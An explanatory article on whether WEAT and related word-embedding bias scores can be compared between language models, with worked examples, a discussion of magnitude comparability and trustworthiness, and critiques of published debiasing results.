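# Magnitude comparability: when word-embedding bias scores such as WEAT can be compared between models

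## What does WEAT measure, and why is it used to compare models?

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for social bias in word embeddings, the vectors that a language model uses to represent words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* to show that embeddings learned from ordinary web text contain the same associations that psychologists find in people, such as men with careers and women with family. Researchers soon began to compare WEAT scores between models, and to treat a lower score after a change meant to reduce a model's bias as evidence that the change worked. Both practices assume that a larger score means more bias.

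### Words as vectors

An embedding gets its numbers from the words that tend to surround a word in text. In GloVe, the embeddings that Caliskan and colleagues mainly used, each word has 300 numbers, which derive from counts of its neighbours in a web crawl of 840 billion words. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how similar two directions are:

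cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

In a WEAT test for gender bias, the targets are words that ought to be neutral between the genders, such as "engineer" and "nurse". Each gender is represented by a list of words called an attribute set, such as "she, woman, female". The association between a target and an attribute set is the average cosine similarity between the target and the words in the set. If "engineer" has a stronger association with the male set than with the female one, its embedding is biased in WEAT's sense. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*,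 illustrate this in two dimensions with a neutral axis midway between "he" and "she", on which every job title ought to lie.

### The word score, the effect size and the permutation test

WEAT's word score is the difference between a target's two associations. For a target t and attribute sets A and B:

s(t, A, B) = mean of cos(t, a) over A − mean of cos(t, b) over B

A positive score means the target leans towards A, and a negative score means it leans towards B. Here are four targets with invented cosines, where A contains only "he" and B contains only "she".

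| Target | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| programmer | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| librarian | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| nurse | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

To get from single words to a result for the whole set, the researcher sorts the targets into two groups of equal size in advance, according to the stereotype under test. Let X be "engineer" and "programmer", and Y "librarian" and "nurse". The effect size is

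d = (mean word score in X − mean word score in Y) / standard deviation of all the word scores

The mean in X is 0.20 and the mean in Y is −0.20, so the numerator is 0.40. The four scores average zero. Their squares add up to 0.20, which gives a variance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.224. The effect size is therefore 0.40 / 0.224, or about 1.79. That is close to the ceiling, since d computed this way always lies between −2 and 2. (Some software divides the squares by three instead of four, the usual correction for small samples. The same four words then give 1.55.)

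The permutation test checks whether the difference between X and Y could be due to chance. Its null hypothesis is that X and Y do not differ in their relative similarity to the two attribute sets. The test statistic is the sum of the word scores in X minus the sum in Y, here 0.40 − (−0.40) = 0.80. The statistic is recomputed for every way of assigning two of the four target words to X and two to Y. The six assignments give 0.80, 0.40, 0, 0, −0.40 and −0.80. The p-value is the share of assignments whose statistic is at least as large as the original. Only the original assignment reaches 0.80, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17.

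The original paper's prose and formula differ in two ways that can confuse a reader who tries to reproduce this. The prose describes permuting the attribute words, but the formula permutes the targets, as above. The formula also counts only reshufflings that strictly exceed the observed value, which would make p zero here, while the prose includes ties.

So the invented embedding has nearly the largest possible effect size, but its p-value is not statistically significant. With only four target words, p can never fall below 1/6, however strong the stereotype. The original test of careers and family had eight words in each group, which allows 12,870 reshufflings, so p can fall below 0.0001.

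### From response times to sentences

WEAT's design comes from a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998. In the IAT, people pair words under time pressure, and they respond faster when they find the paired concepts similar. Someone who pairs flowers with pleasant words faster than insects with pleasant words shows an association between flowers and pleasantness. WEAT replaces response time with cosine similarity and takes its word lists from the psychological studies.

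Caliskan and colleagues began with flowers and insects because the association is uncontroversial. The effect size was 1.35 in a human study with 32 participants and 1.50 in GloVe. They then tested European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words (1.17 in people, 1.41 in GloVe), and male and female names with career and family words (0.72 in people, 1.81 in GloVe). In these two tests the names are the targets and the other words are the attributes, the reverse of the job-title example, but the arithmetic is the same. They reproduced every association they tried. Across 50 occupations, a related score for single words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in the job. These results are good evidence that differences in cosine similarity reflect real patterns in language and society.

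WEAT and IAT effect sizes share a name and a formula, but the variation in the IAT comes from people and their response times, while in WEAT it comes from the words on a list. GloVe's effect size of 1.81 for careers, compared with 0.72 for people, is therefore not evidence that GloVe is two and a half times as biased. Caliskan and colleagues ruled out that reading themselves. Psychology's rule of thumb that 0.8 is "large" does not carry over to WEAT either.

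The same paper also contains the first side-by-side results for two embeddings. On word2vec, trained on a news corpus roughly a tenth the size, the first test of European and African American names gave 0.58 instead of 1.41, and the test of young and old people's names gave −0.08 instead of 1.21. The authors treated the word2vec results as a replication. They noted that names are rarer in the smaller corpus, which makes the statistics noisier, and they did not conclude that word2vec was fairer.

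Newer models give a word a different vector in each context, or represent whole sentences. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), May, Wang and colleagues extended WEAT to these models with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They put each word into bland templates to make sentences such as "This is Katie." and "There is love.", then applied WEAT's formulas unchanged to the sentence vectors. They tested seven encoders, from a simple average of GloVe vectors to BERT, Google's 2018 language model.

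On single words, the career and family test gave 1.81 for the GloVe average, 0.21 for BERT and −0.45 for ELMo, another of the newer encoders. The newer encoders also scored low on the flowers and insects test, where ELMo, GPT and BERT scored −0.03, 0.20 and 0.22, while the four older encoders scored between 1.24 and 1.56. BERT's training text presumably still favored flowers over insects, so the low scores more likely mean that cosine similarity between these vectors captures less of what the model has learned than that gender bias has fallen. May and colleagues raised that possibility. With full sentences, the three newer encoders did associate flowers with pleasantness, at 0.42 to 0.81, but still scored well below the others.

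### Detecting a bias and measuring its size

WEAT's permutation test was designed to detect whether these jobs and these genders are associated beyond what a random grouping of the words would produce. A low p-value is evidence of an association, but a high one is inconclusive, because the association may be absent or the word lists may be too short or badly chosen. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz et al., 2024) describes this as a general limit of WEAT, which can confirm that a stereotype exists in a model but cannot prove that it does not.

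Quantifying bias means measuring how strong an association is and whether it is stronger than in another model. This has to be judged by effect size, because significance is a poor guide to strength. In the SEAT results, an effect size of 0.32 for one encoder on European and African American names is significant at the 0.01 level, while an effect size of 0.91 for GPT, on a test of men's and women's names with words about likability, is not. May and colleagues wrote that, once one controls for significance, a larger effect size reflects a more severe bias. But in their conclusion they warned strongly against using the average significant effect size as an absolute measure of bias.

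Despite this warning, researchers were already using WEAT by 2019 to judge debiasing methods, which alter a model or its embeddings to remove bias. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, shrank the directions in which a chosen list of gendered words varies most. With a list of pronouns, their method cut GloVe's effect size for careers and family from 1.78 to 0.13 and raised the p-value to 0.40. They took a larger absolute effect size to mean a larger bias, and a p-value of at least 0.05 to indicate a lack of bias. The drop in effect size is large, but the p-value does not indicate a lack of bias, because failing to find an association does not show that there is none. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) raises the same objection to another debiasing method whose SEAT results were not statistically significant.

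Comparing different models requires one more assumption, which Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez stated explicitly in *WEFE*. Their framework ranks embeddings by fairness. It defines an order for every bias score, and the model with the lower value on a given test counts as less biased. For WEAT, "lower" means closer to zero. They ranked seven sets of embeddings on seven gender tests. By effect size, a debiased version of word2vec came first at 0.08, GloVe vectors trained on Twitter third at 0.41, the original word2vec sixth at 0.82, and GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news last at 0.84.

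They also ranked the same embeddings by WEAT's test statistic, the sum without the division by the standard deviation. The GloVe vectors that had ranked last moved up to fourth. Both rankings start from the same word scores, so a model's rank depends at least partly on the choice of formula. WEFE, the software that accompanies the framework, computes the p-value only if the user switches it on.

In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared several debiasing methods for sentence encoders by their average absolute effect size on six gender tests from SEAT. BERT's average was 0.620 before debiasing. The best method, which repeatedly trains a classifier to predict gender from the embedding and removes the information the classifier relied on, lowered it to 0.204. Two other methods, which retrain the model on altered text or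 with altered settings, raised it to 0.722 and 0.765.

Before debiasing, GPT-2 scored 0.113 on SEAT, with no significant result on any of the six tests, and every debiasing method made its score worse. If SEAT scores measured the amount of bias, GPT-2 would have less than a fifth of BERT's. Meade and colleagues did not believe this, and took the result as a reason to doubt SEAT. Their StereoSet results support that doubt. StereoSet counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, so an unbiased model would score 50%. On gender, BERT scored 60.28% and GPT-2 scored 62.65%. StereoSet measures something different from SEAT, so it cannot settle which model is more biased. But SEAT gives BERT a score more than five times GPT-2's, while StereoSet gives GPT-2 a slightly higher score, and this disagreement should worry anyone who ranks models by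 SEAT.

Meade and colleagues print an effect size formula with a different denominator from the original. It takes the standard deviation over the attribute words instead of the targets. For the four job titles above, this version gives exactly 2.00 instead of 1.79. With one word in each attribute set, it gives 2 or −2 whenever the two groups of targets differ at all. If the code follows the printed formula, its d is not the same quantity as the d in papers that use the original formula.

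Researchers have used SEAT effect sizes to rank competing methods since 2019, and they still do. For example, *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its debiasing method gives BERT the lowest SEAT effect sizes for both gender and race. The paper also uses StereoSet and a similar benchmark of sentence pairs, so its case does not rest on SEAT alone.

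Word2vec's score of 0.82 and the Twitter vectors' score of 0.41 show that word2vec contains more gender bias only if both scores are on the same scale, and it is not obvious that they are. "He" and "she" may lie far apart in one embedding and close together in the other, which changes how large a word score can get. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall size of the word scores, so if every word score in the table above were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.79. Schröder and colleagues proposed formal requirements that a score should meet before anyone compares its sizes across models. Unless WEAT meets requirements of that kind, the difference between 0.82 and 0.41 may reflect how the two embeddings arrange their vectors rather than how biased they are.

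## What must a bias score satisfy before its sizes can be compared?

Schröder and colleagues proposed two requirements for bias scores in 2021 and refined them up to 2024. Magnitude comparability means that a score has the same highest and lowest possible values in every model. Trustworthiness means that a score gives its "no bias" value exactly when there is no bias. Checking trustworthiness requires a definition of bias, so the framework starts with one.

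### When a target or a set is biased

In their conference paper of 2024, Schröder and colleagues extend WEAT's notion of bias from two groups to any number. Each group i has an attribute set Aᵢ, and s(t, Aᵢ) is the association between a target t and that set. A target that ought to be neutral is biased if there are two groups for which

s(t, Aᵢ) > s(t, Aⱼ)

With two groups, a target is biased exactly when its WEAT word score is nonzero. With three religious groups and associations of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, the target is biased because it is less associated with one group than with the other two.

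A set of targets is biased if at least one target in it is biased, even if all the others are neutral or another is equally biased in the opposite direction.

The definition only applies to target words that ought to be neutral between the groups, such as "nurse". "Aunt" is closer to female words because of what it means, and nobody would call that a bias. Each attribute also needs a counterpart in the other sets that differs from it only in the group, as "she, female, woman" match "he, male, man". If one list contained "queen" and the other "boy", a target related to royalty could be closer to the first list for that reason alone.

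The definition of bias has no threshold, so a target with associations of 0.301 and 0.300 counts as biased. Two averages of measured cosines are almost never exactly equal, so practically every set of real job titles is biased in every model, and the definition alone cannot rank models. It specifies only what counts as no bias, so a score is needed to measure how much bias there is.

The definition also covers only one kind of bias. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that a classifier or a clustering algorithm could still recover stereotyped groups of words after debiasing had removed the words' correlation with gender. For example, "nurse" may be equally close to "he" and "she" and still lie next to "hairdresser" and far from "engineer". Schröder and colleagues replied that the debiasing may have been incomplete, or that the groups may differ in other ways that coincide with gender,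 such as the type of work. Either explanation may be right, but a word can still be neutral by their definition and have stereotyped neighbours, and a score built on the definition will not detect that.

### Magnitude comparability

Let b(T, A) be the score of a set of targets T, given the attribute sets A. The set may contain a single target. The score is magnitude-comparable if, for a fixed number of targets,

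max b(T, A) = b_max for every A

min b(T, A) = b_min for every A

where the maximum and minimum are over all possible sets T of that size. "All possible" includes vectors that belong to no word. Imagine placing the targets anywhere in the embedding space to get the highest score, then changing the attribute vectors and trying again. The highest score has to be the same both times, and so does the lowest. This is a property of the formula, so one can prove or disprove it with algebra, without testing any model.

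The number of targets has to stay fixed because the range of some formulas grows with it. For example, a sum of word scores can get larger with twenty targets than with ten. A score can meet the requirement even if its range grows this way, so researchers who rely on the requirement should use the same number of targets in each model.

The requirement is about the attribute vectors because each model has its own vectors for words like "he" and "she", even when the word lists are the same. Schröder and colleagues found that the distance between the average vectors of the same 25 male and 25 female words varied widely across ten language models. The comparison is meant to be about the job titles, so these distances shouldn't affect it. The phrase "for every A" also covers a change of word lists within one model, say from "he" and "she" to "man" and "woman".

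This invented example has two dimensions and a vertical neutral axis. In model 1, "he" is (0.6, 0.8) and "she" is (−0.6, 0.8), so they are about 74 degrees apart. In model 2, they are (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.28, 0.96), about 33 degrees apart. The job titles have the same vectors in both models: "engineer" is (0.7, 0.71), "teacher" is (0, 1) and "nurse" is (−0.7, 0.71). A target's gap is the absolute value of its word score, and the set's score is the average gap.

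| Target | Model 1: "he" | Model 1: "she" | Model 1: gap | Model 2: "he" | Model 2: "she" | Model 2: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| teacher | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| nurse | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Average gap | | | 0.56 | | | 0.26 |
| Highest possible average gap | | | 1.20 | | | 0.56 |

The average is highest when all three targets are at (1, 0), at right angles to the neutral axis. The job titles are in the same place in both models, yet model 2's score is less than half of model 1's. A score of 0.56 is the maximum possible in model 2 but less than half of the maximum in model 1. So the average gap is not magnitude-comparable, and neither is WEAT's word score, for the same reason.

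Dividing by each model's maximum solves this. Both models then score 0.47, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 regardless of where the pronoun vectors lie. *The SAME Score* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2022) uses this division in SAME, its proposed replacement for WEAT.

Schröder and colleagues call fixed extremes a necessary condition for comparing models, but a score that has them may still be unfit for the purpose.

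### Trustworthiness

Let b₀ be the value of a score that stands for no bias. It need not be the lowest value. On a scale from −1 to 1, where the sign shows which group a target leans towards, b₀ is 0 and the lowest value is −1. A score for single targets is unbiased-trustworthy if

b(t, A) = b₀ ⟺ s(t, Aᵢ) = s(t, Aⱼ) for all groups i and j

A score for sets is unbiased-trustworthy if

b(T, A) = b₀ ⟺ s(t, Aᵢ) = s(t, Aⱼ) for all groups i and j and every target t in T

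The arrow means "if and only if". The score must be b₀ whenever every target is neutral, so that neutral targets are never reported as biased, and it must not be b₀ in any other case, so that bias is never missed.

A score that lets opposite biases cancel can make a biased model look unbiased. Suppose the word scores are 0.30 for "engineer", 0 for "teacher" and −0.30 for "nurse". Their plain average is 0, although two of the three targets are biased. The average gap, which ignores the signs, is 0.20.

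A score can miss bias even without cancellation. If "engineer" becomes neutral as well, the gaps are 0, 0 and 0.30. The median gap is then 0, because the two neutral words outnumber "nurse", while the average gap is 0.10. A score can also indicate bias when there is none. Suppose the score is the average association with the male words, with 0 as its "no bias" value. If all three targets have an association of 0.30 with both groups, all three are neutral, but the score is 0.30.

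Schröder and colleagues set this strict requirement because a biased target can do harm even when the biases across the set cancel out. If a recruitment tool associates "engineer" with men, also associating "nurse" with women does not make it fairer to female engineers. A single biased target among a thousand must change a trustworthy score, but the change can be tiny. Such a score can therefore still suit someone choosing between two models, who may care more about the overall level of bias than about one word.

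A score can meet either requirement without the other. The average gap is trustworthy because it is zero only when every gap is zero, but its maximum differs between the two models above. Dividing the plain average of the word scores by each model's maximum gives a score that runs from −1 to 1 in every model, but opposite biases still cancel.

However, no score can meet both requirements if they are taken literally. "Every A" includes the case where the average vectors of the groups coincide. All targets are then equally associated with all groups, so a trustworthy score is always b₀, which makes b₀ both its maximum and its minimum. Magnitude comparability would then require the same maximum and minimum for all other attribute vectors, so the score would always be b₀. In their definition of SAME, Schröder and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the averages differ. The formal requirement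 must include this assumption, although the averages practically always differ with real word lists.

### Skew and stereotype

A set of targets can be biased in two ways, and some scores detect only one of them. In 2021 Schröder and colleagues therefore defined two further properties, based on a distinction that Daniel de Vassimon Manela and colleagues had drawn that year in a study of how language models resolve gendered pronouns. A set has a skew if its targets lean on average towards one group:

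mean of s(t, Aᵢ) over T > mean of s(t, Aⱼ) over T

It has a stereotype if two of its targets, t₁ and t₂, differ in how they lean:

s(t₁, Aᵢ) − s(t₁, Aⱼ) ≠ s(t₂, Aᵢ) − s(t₂, Aⱼ)

A score is skew-sensitive if it differs from b₀ whenever there is a skew, and stereotype-sensitive if it differs from b₀ whenever there is a stereotype. The following invented word scores are positive for targets that lean towards men.

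| Set | engineer | teacher | nurse | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Stereotype only | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the set with both skew and stereotype, all three jobs lean towards men, but by different amounts. This still counts as a stereotype because the formula only measures whether the word scores differ, so the targets need not lean in opposite directions. The average detects skew but misses the set with only a stereotype, while the standard deviation detects stereotype but misses the set with only skew.

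Schröder and colleagues prove that every trustworthy set score is both skew-sensitive and stereotype-sensitive. To show skew-sensitivity, suppose the targets' average association with men is higher than their average association with women. The averages would be equal if every target were equally associated with both, so at least one target is biased and a trustworthy score cannot be b₀. To show stereotype-sensitivity, suppose two targets have different word scores, such as 0.30 and 0. The two scores cannot both be zero, so at least one of these targets is biased and a trustworthy score again cannot be b₀.

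The theorem is useful mainly for showing that a score is not trustworthy. It is enough to find one skewed or stereotyped set for which the score is b₀, and the table has such a set for each of the two scores, the average and the standard deviation.

The converse is also almost true, although the draft does not mention it. Suppose a score has both sensitivities and equals b₀ for some set. Then the set has no stereotype, so its word scores are all equal, and no skew, so their average is zero. Every word score is therefore zero. With more than two groups, the same argument applies to each pair. The two sensitivities together therefore prevent a biased set from scoring b₀, and trustworthiness adds only the requirement that an unbiased set score b₀.

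Neither property requires a score to grow with the bias. The draft explains skew-sensitivity by saying that a score "should increase" when the targets lean towards one group, but the formula requires only that the score differ from b₀. Scores of 0.2 for a slight skew and 0.1 for a severe one would satisfy the formula.

### Earlier criticism and changes of wording

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* by Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst (2019) showed that WEAT can overestimate bias, and that a result can be made statistically insignificant by the choice of attribute words. It was the only earlier theoretical analysis of such scores that Schröder and colleagues knew of in 2021. They added that WEAT can also underestimate bias, and that its results are not comparable between embeddings.

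Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that the length of a word vector carries information, so bias scores should use the inner product, which keeps the lengths that cosine similarity divides out. Schröder and colleagues did not adopt the inner product. They argued that it is unclear how far this information affects fairness, and that some applications, such as document clustering, may rely on cosine similarity directly. Dividing by length also gives every target the same weight in a set score. Under the inner product, the lengths of the attribute vectors can turn a neutral target into a biased one, but the target's own length cannot, because it multiplies all the target's associations equally.

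By 2024, Schröder and colleagues counted a second theoretical work, by Yupei Du, Qixiang Fang and Dong Nguyen (2021), on the reliability of gender bias scores. Du and colleagues asked whether similar scores agree, whether a score is consistent across words for the same concept, and whether it is stable when measured again on other data. These checks are useful but do not replace magnitude comparability, because a score could be perfectly stable within each model and still have a different maximum in each.

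The formulas for the two requirements have hardly changed since 2021, but the surrounding text has changed more. The first draft discussed several definitions of bias from the literature but gave no formal definition of its own. The conference paper defines a biased target and a biased set before it introduces the requirements. The draft also called b₀ the "minimal bias score", which is wrong for any signed score, and the conference paper states that b₀ and the minimum can differ. Skew- and stereotype-sensitivity do not appear in the conference paper.

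The description of magnitude comparability has changed the most. In 2021, a score's extremes were supposed to depend only on the target word. That cannot be quite right, since every cosine score depends on where the target lies relative to the attributes, and the conference paper adds this relation. Schröder and colleagues' 2024 revision of *The SAME Score* goes further and describes scores as comparable when their size depends only on bias, not on other structural properties of the embedding space. The formula below this description is much weaker, because it fixes only the two ends of the scale.

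## Does WEAT meet the requirements?

WEAT's word score is trustworthy, but it is not magnitude-comparable because its range differs from model to model. WEAT's effect size has the same range in every model, which makes it magnitude-comparable, but it is not trustworthy because it can be zero when targets are biased and is undefined when every target is neutral. Schröder and colleagues showed this in their 2021 draft, and their 2024 conference paper adds an explicit formula for the word score's range.

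### The range of the word score

Let â be the average of the vectors in A after scaling each of them to length 1, and let b̂ be the same average for B. A cosine is the dot product of two vectors of length 1. A target's average cosine with the words in A is therefore the dot product of its own scaled vector with â, and the word score becomes

s(t, A, B) = (t / ‖t‖) · â − (t / ‖t‖) · b̂

= (t / ‖t‖) · (â − b̂)

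= cos(t, â − b̂) · ‖â − b̂‖

If A holds the male words and B the female words, â − b̂ is a bias direction that runs from the female average to the male average. The cosine measures how closely the target lines up with that direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The other factor, the mean attribute difference ‖â − b̂‖, does not depend on the target. The word score therefore ranges from −‖â − b̂‖, when the target points opposite to the bias direction, to ‖â − b̂‖, when it points along it. These limits depend on the attribute vectors, so the word score is not magnitude-comparable.

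When each attribute set has one word, the mean attribute difference is 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two words. Suppose "he" and "she" are 60° apart in one model and 120° apart in another. The word score then ranges from −1 to 1 in the first model and from −1.73 to 1.73 in the second.

| Angle between target and bias direction | Cosine | Word score, "he" and "she" 60° apart | Word score, "he" and "she" 120° apart |
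|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

A word score of 0.87 is 87% of the maximum in the first model and 50% in the second. The highest possible average gaps in the earlier example, 1.20 for pronouns 74 degrees apart and 0.56 for pronouns 33 degrees apart, were also mean attribute differences.

With longer lists, the range also depends on how similar the words within each list are. Expanding the square gives

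‖â − b̂‖² = (average cosine within A) + (average cosine within B) − 2 × (average cosine between A and B)

where the averages within a list include each word's cosine of 1 with itself. Neither of those averages can exceed 1. If a model's vectors crowd together so much that the average cosine between a male and a female word is 0.9, the mean attribute difference is at most √0.2, or about 0.45. No job title in such a model can have a word score above 0.45, however strongly the model ties it to men. Adding words to a list changes the range as well, so two word scores from the same model are on different scales if they come from different lists.

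The word score is trustworthy because it is the difference between two associations, so it is zero exactly when they are equal. Geometrically, a neutral target is perpendicular to the bias direction.

Within one model and with fixed attribute lists, the mean attribute difference is the same for every target. We can therefore safely conclude that "nurse" is more biased than "teacher" in BERT because its word score is further from zero, but not that "nurse" is more biased in BERT than in GPT-2.

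WEAT's test statistic, the sum of the word scores in X minus the sum in Y, has the same fault. With m target words in each group, its maximum is 2m‖â − b̂‖, which can differ from one embedding to the next. Badilla and colleagues ranked seven sets of embeddings by this statistic, so the GloVe vectors that rose from last place to fourth may have risen only because the maximums differed.

The formula may also explain why WEAT can still detect gender bias after debiasing. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, a page of documentation for a fairness toolkit, reports this result for word2vec debiased with the method of Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, which removes a gender direction from the word vectors. Perhaps the method removed one direction and WEAT measured along another, which is a simpler explanation than the page's suggestion that WEAT may measure bias "in a more profound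 sense". A target word's score is zero only when its vector is at right angles to â − b̂, and a gender direction calculated from other words or in another way will usually differ from â − b̂.

### The mean attribute difference in ten models

These are the mean attribute differences that Schröder and colleagues found in the ten language models mentioned earlier.

| Model | Mean attribute difference |
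|---|---|
| distilroberta-base | 0.198 |
| roberta-base | 0.235 |
| distilbert-base-uncased | 0.433 |
| electra-base-generator | 0.518 |
| bert-base-uncased | 0.568 |
| openai-gpt | 0.728 |
| gpt2 | 0.842 |
| albert-base-v2 | 1.123 |
| bert-large-uncased | 1.123 |
| xlnet-base-cased | 5.206 |

They concluded that the sizes of word scores are not comparable between these models. If the table gives the true ranges, a word score of 0.198 is the maximum in distilroberta-base but less than 4% of the maximum in XLNet.

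The value for XLNet, 5.206, is impossible under the paper's own definition. The average of vectors of length 1 has a length of at most 1, so two such averages are at most 2 apart. The calculation almost certainly used the raw vectors without scaling them to length 1. The other nine values are all below 2, but they presumably come from the same calculation, so they may be wrong too. They would be too large if the raw vectors were longer than 1 and too small if they were shorter.

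Raw vectors differ in length between models, and cosine similarity ignores length, so the 26-fold difference between the top and bottom of the table doesn't reliably measure how much the ranges of the word score differ. The proof is pure algebra and doesn't depend on the table, but whether the ranges differ by 10% or by a factor of ten will remain unknown until someone repeats the calculation with scaled vectors.

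### Why the effect size cannot exceed 2

Every word score contains the factor ‖â − b̂‖, the distance between the male and female averages. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the effect size, so it cancels. The effect size therefore depends only on the targets' cosines with the bias direction.

A short calculation gives the exact range. Let Δ be the mean word score in X minus the mean in Y, and let v be the variance within the groups, averaged over the two. If the groups are equal in size, the overall mean lies halfway between the two group means, at a distance of Δ/2 from each. The variance of all the word scores is then the variance within the groups plus the variance between them:

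σ² = v + Δ²/4

The effect size is Δ/σ. For a positive Δ, this is

d = Δ / √(v + Δ²/4) = 2 / √(1 + 4v/Δ²)

A negative Δ gives the same expression with a minus sign. Since v cannot be negative, the square root in the last expression is at least 1, so d lies between −2 and 2. The four job titles in the first example have word scores of 0.30 and 0.10 in X and −0.10 and −0.30 in Y, so Δ is 0.40, v is 0.01, and the formula gives 1.79, as before.

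Proving comparability also requires showing that some targets reach 2 and −2 in every model. If all the targets in X are at one point along the bias direction and all the targets in Y are at the opposite point, then v is zero and d is 2. Swapping the groups gives −2. This works for any attribute vectors as long as the averages â and b̂ differ, so the effect size is magnitude-comparable.

Schröder and colleagues derive the same bound from a more general lemma, which they prove with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for finding a maximum under constraints. According to the lemma, the deviations of any m out of n numbers from the overall mean, in units of the standard deviation, add up to at most √(m(n − m)). For groups of unequal size, the effect size is therefore at most n/√(m(n − m)). With two targets in X and eight in Y, for example, the maximum is 2.5. WEAT requires equal groups,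 and dropping that requirement changes the scale.

The maximum effect size also depends on how the software calculates the standard deviation. Fair Embedding Engine's *Source code for fee.metrics.weat* uses NumPy's default, which divides the sum of squares by the number of targets, so the maximum is 2. In software that divides by one less than the number of targets, the maximum is √3, or about 1.73, for four targets and 1.94 for sixteen. The requirement holds under either convention when the number of targets is fixed. But with four targets, an effect size of 1.73 is the maximum under the second convention and well below the maximum under the first.

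### A larger effect size does not mean more bias

The effect size d depends only on the ratio of v to Δ². It is high when the word scores within each group are close together compared with the gap between the groups, so it doesn't measure the absolute size of the gap. The following word scores are invented.

| Word scores in X | Word scores in Y | Average gap (ignoring signs) | Δ | v | Effect size |
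|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 1.66 |
| 0.05, 0.01 | −0.01, −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 1.66 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.00 |

Every target in the second row is at least as biased as its counterpart in the first, and two of them are five times as biased. The effect size is lower, though, because the scores within each group are further apart. In the third row, every word score is a tenth of its value in the second, but the effect size is the same. A debiasing method that removed 90% of the bias from every job title would therefore leave the effect size unchanged.

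In the fourth row all four jobs lean towards men, and the effect size is at its maximum. A lemma by Schröder and colleagues shows that it is enough for all the scores in X to be equal and all the scores in Y to equal some other number. Their statement that the effect size reaches its extremes only if the scores in Y are the exact negatives of those in X is therefore too strict. For example, scores of 0.3001 throughout X and 0.3000 throughout Y would give an effect size of 2. Adding the same amount to every word score changes neither Δ nor v, so the effect size cannot detect a skew.

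Schröder and colleagues make a related slip in their 2021 draft when they state that the effect size depends on the variance within the groups but not on the difference between the groups. This is true only when the variance is zero. Otherwise, a larger difference raises the effect size, as long as the variance within the groups does not grow with it.

Lowering one extreme word score can raise the effect size. Suppose a test has eight jobs in each group, the same size as the original test of careers and family. "Engineer" has a word score of 0.50, the seven other jobs in X have 0.01, and all eight jobs in Y have −0.01. The effect size is 0.67. If a debiasing method lowers the score of "engineer" to 0.01 and changes nothing else, the average word score, ignoring signs, falls by about three quarters, from 0.041 to 0.010, but the effect size rises to 2.

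The effect size also doesn't grow in proportion to the gap between the groups. If the gap is twice the standard deviation within the groups, the effect size is 1.41. Doubling the gap raises the effect size to 1.79, and a second doubling raises it only to 1.94. Near the ceiling, a small difference between two effect sizes can therefore correspond to a large difference in the gap.

In Badilla and colleagues' ranking, word2vec had an effect size of 0.82 and the GloVe vectors trained on Twitter had one of 0.41. Those are averages over seven tests, but suppose each came from a single test. By the formula, the standard deviation within the groups is then 1.1 times the gap between them in word2vec and 2.4 times the gap in the Twitter vectors. The two groups of words therefore differ more in word2vec, relative to the variation inside each group. But if the standard deviation within the groups is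 three times larger in the Twitter vectors, the gap itself is 1.4 times larger there. So although the effect sizes are on the same scale, they don't show which embedding associates the words more strongly with gender.

### Biased sets can score zero, and neutral sets have no score

The effect size's "no bias" value is 0, and it fails the requirement of trustworthiness in both directions.

Suppose X contains "engineer", with a word score of 0.3, and "programmer", with a score of 0, while Y contains "secretary", with 0.3, and "librarian", with 0. Both groups have a mean of 0.15, so Δ and the effect size are both zero, although two of the four targets are biased. Schröder and colleagues prove the general result with an example of this form and show that such vectors exist. If each attribute set has one word and all vectors have length 1, two targets have the same word score whenever their difference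 is at right angles to the bias direction, even if they lie far apart in the embedding space.

WEAT can give the same effect size even when the target words are more biased. For example, if target sets X and Y each contain two words, with association scores of 0.3 and −0.3, every word is biased, but the effect size is zero because the two sets have the same mean score.

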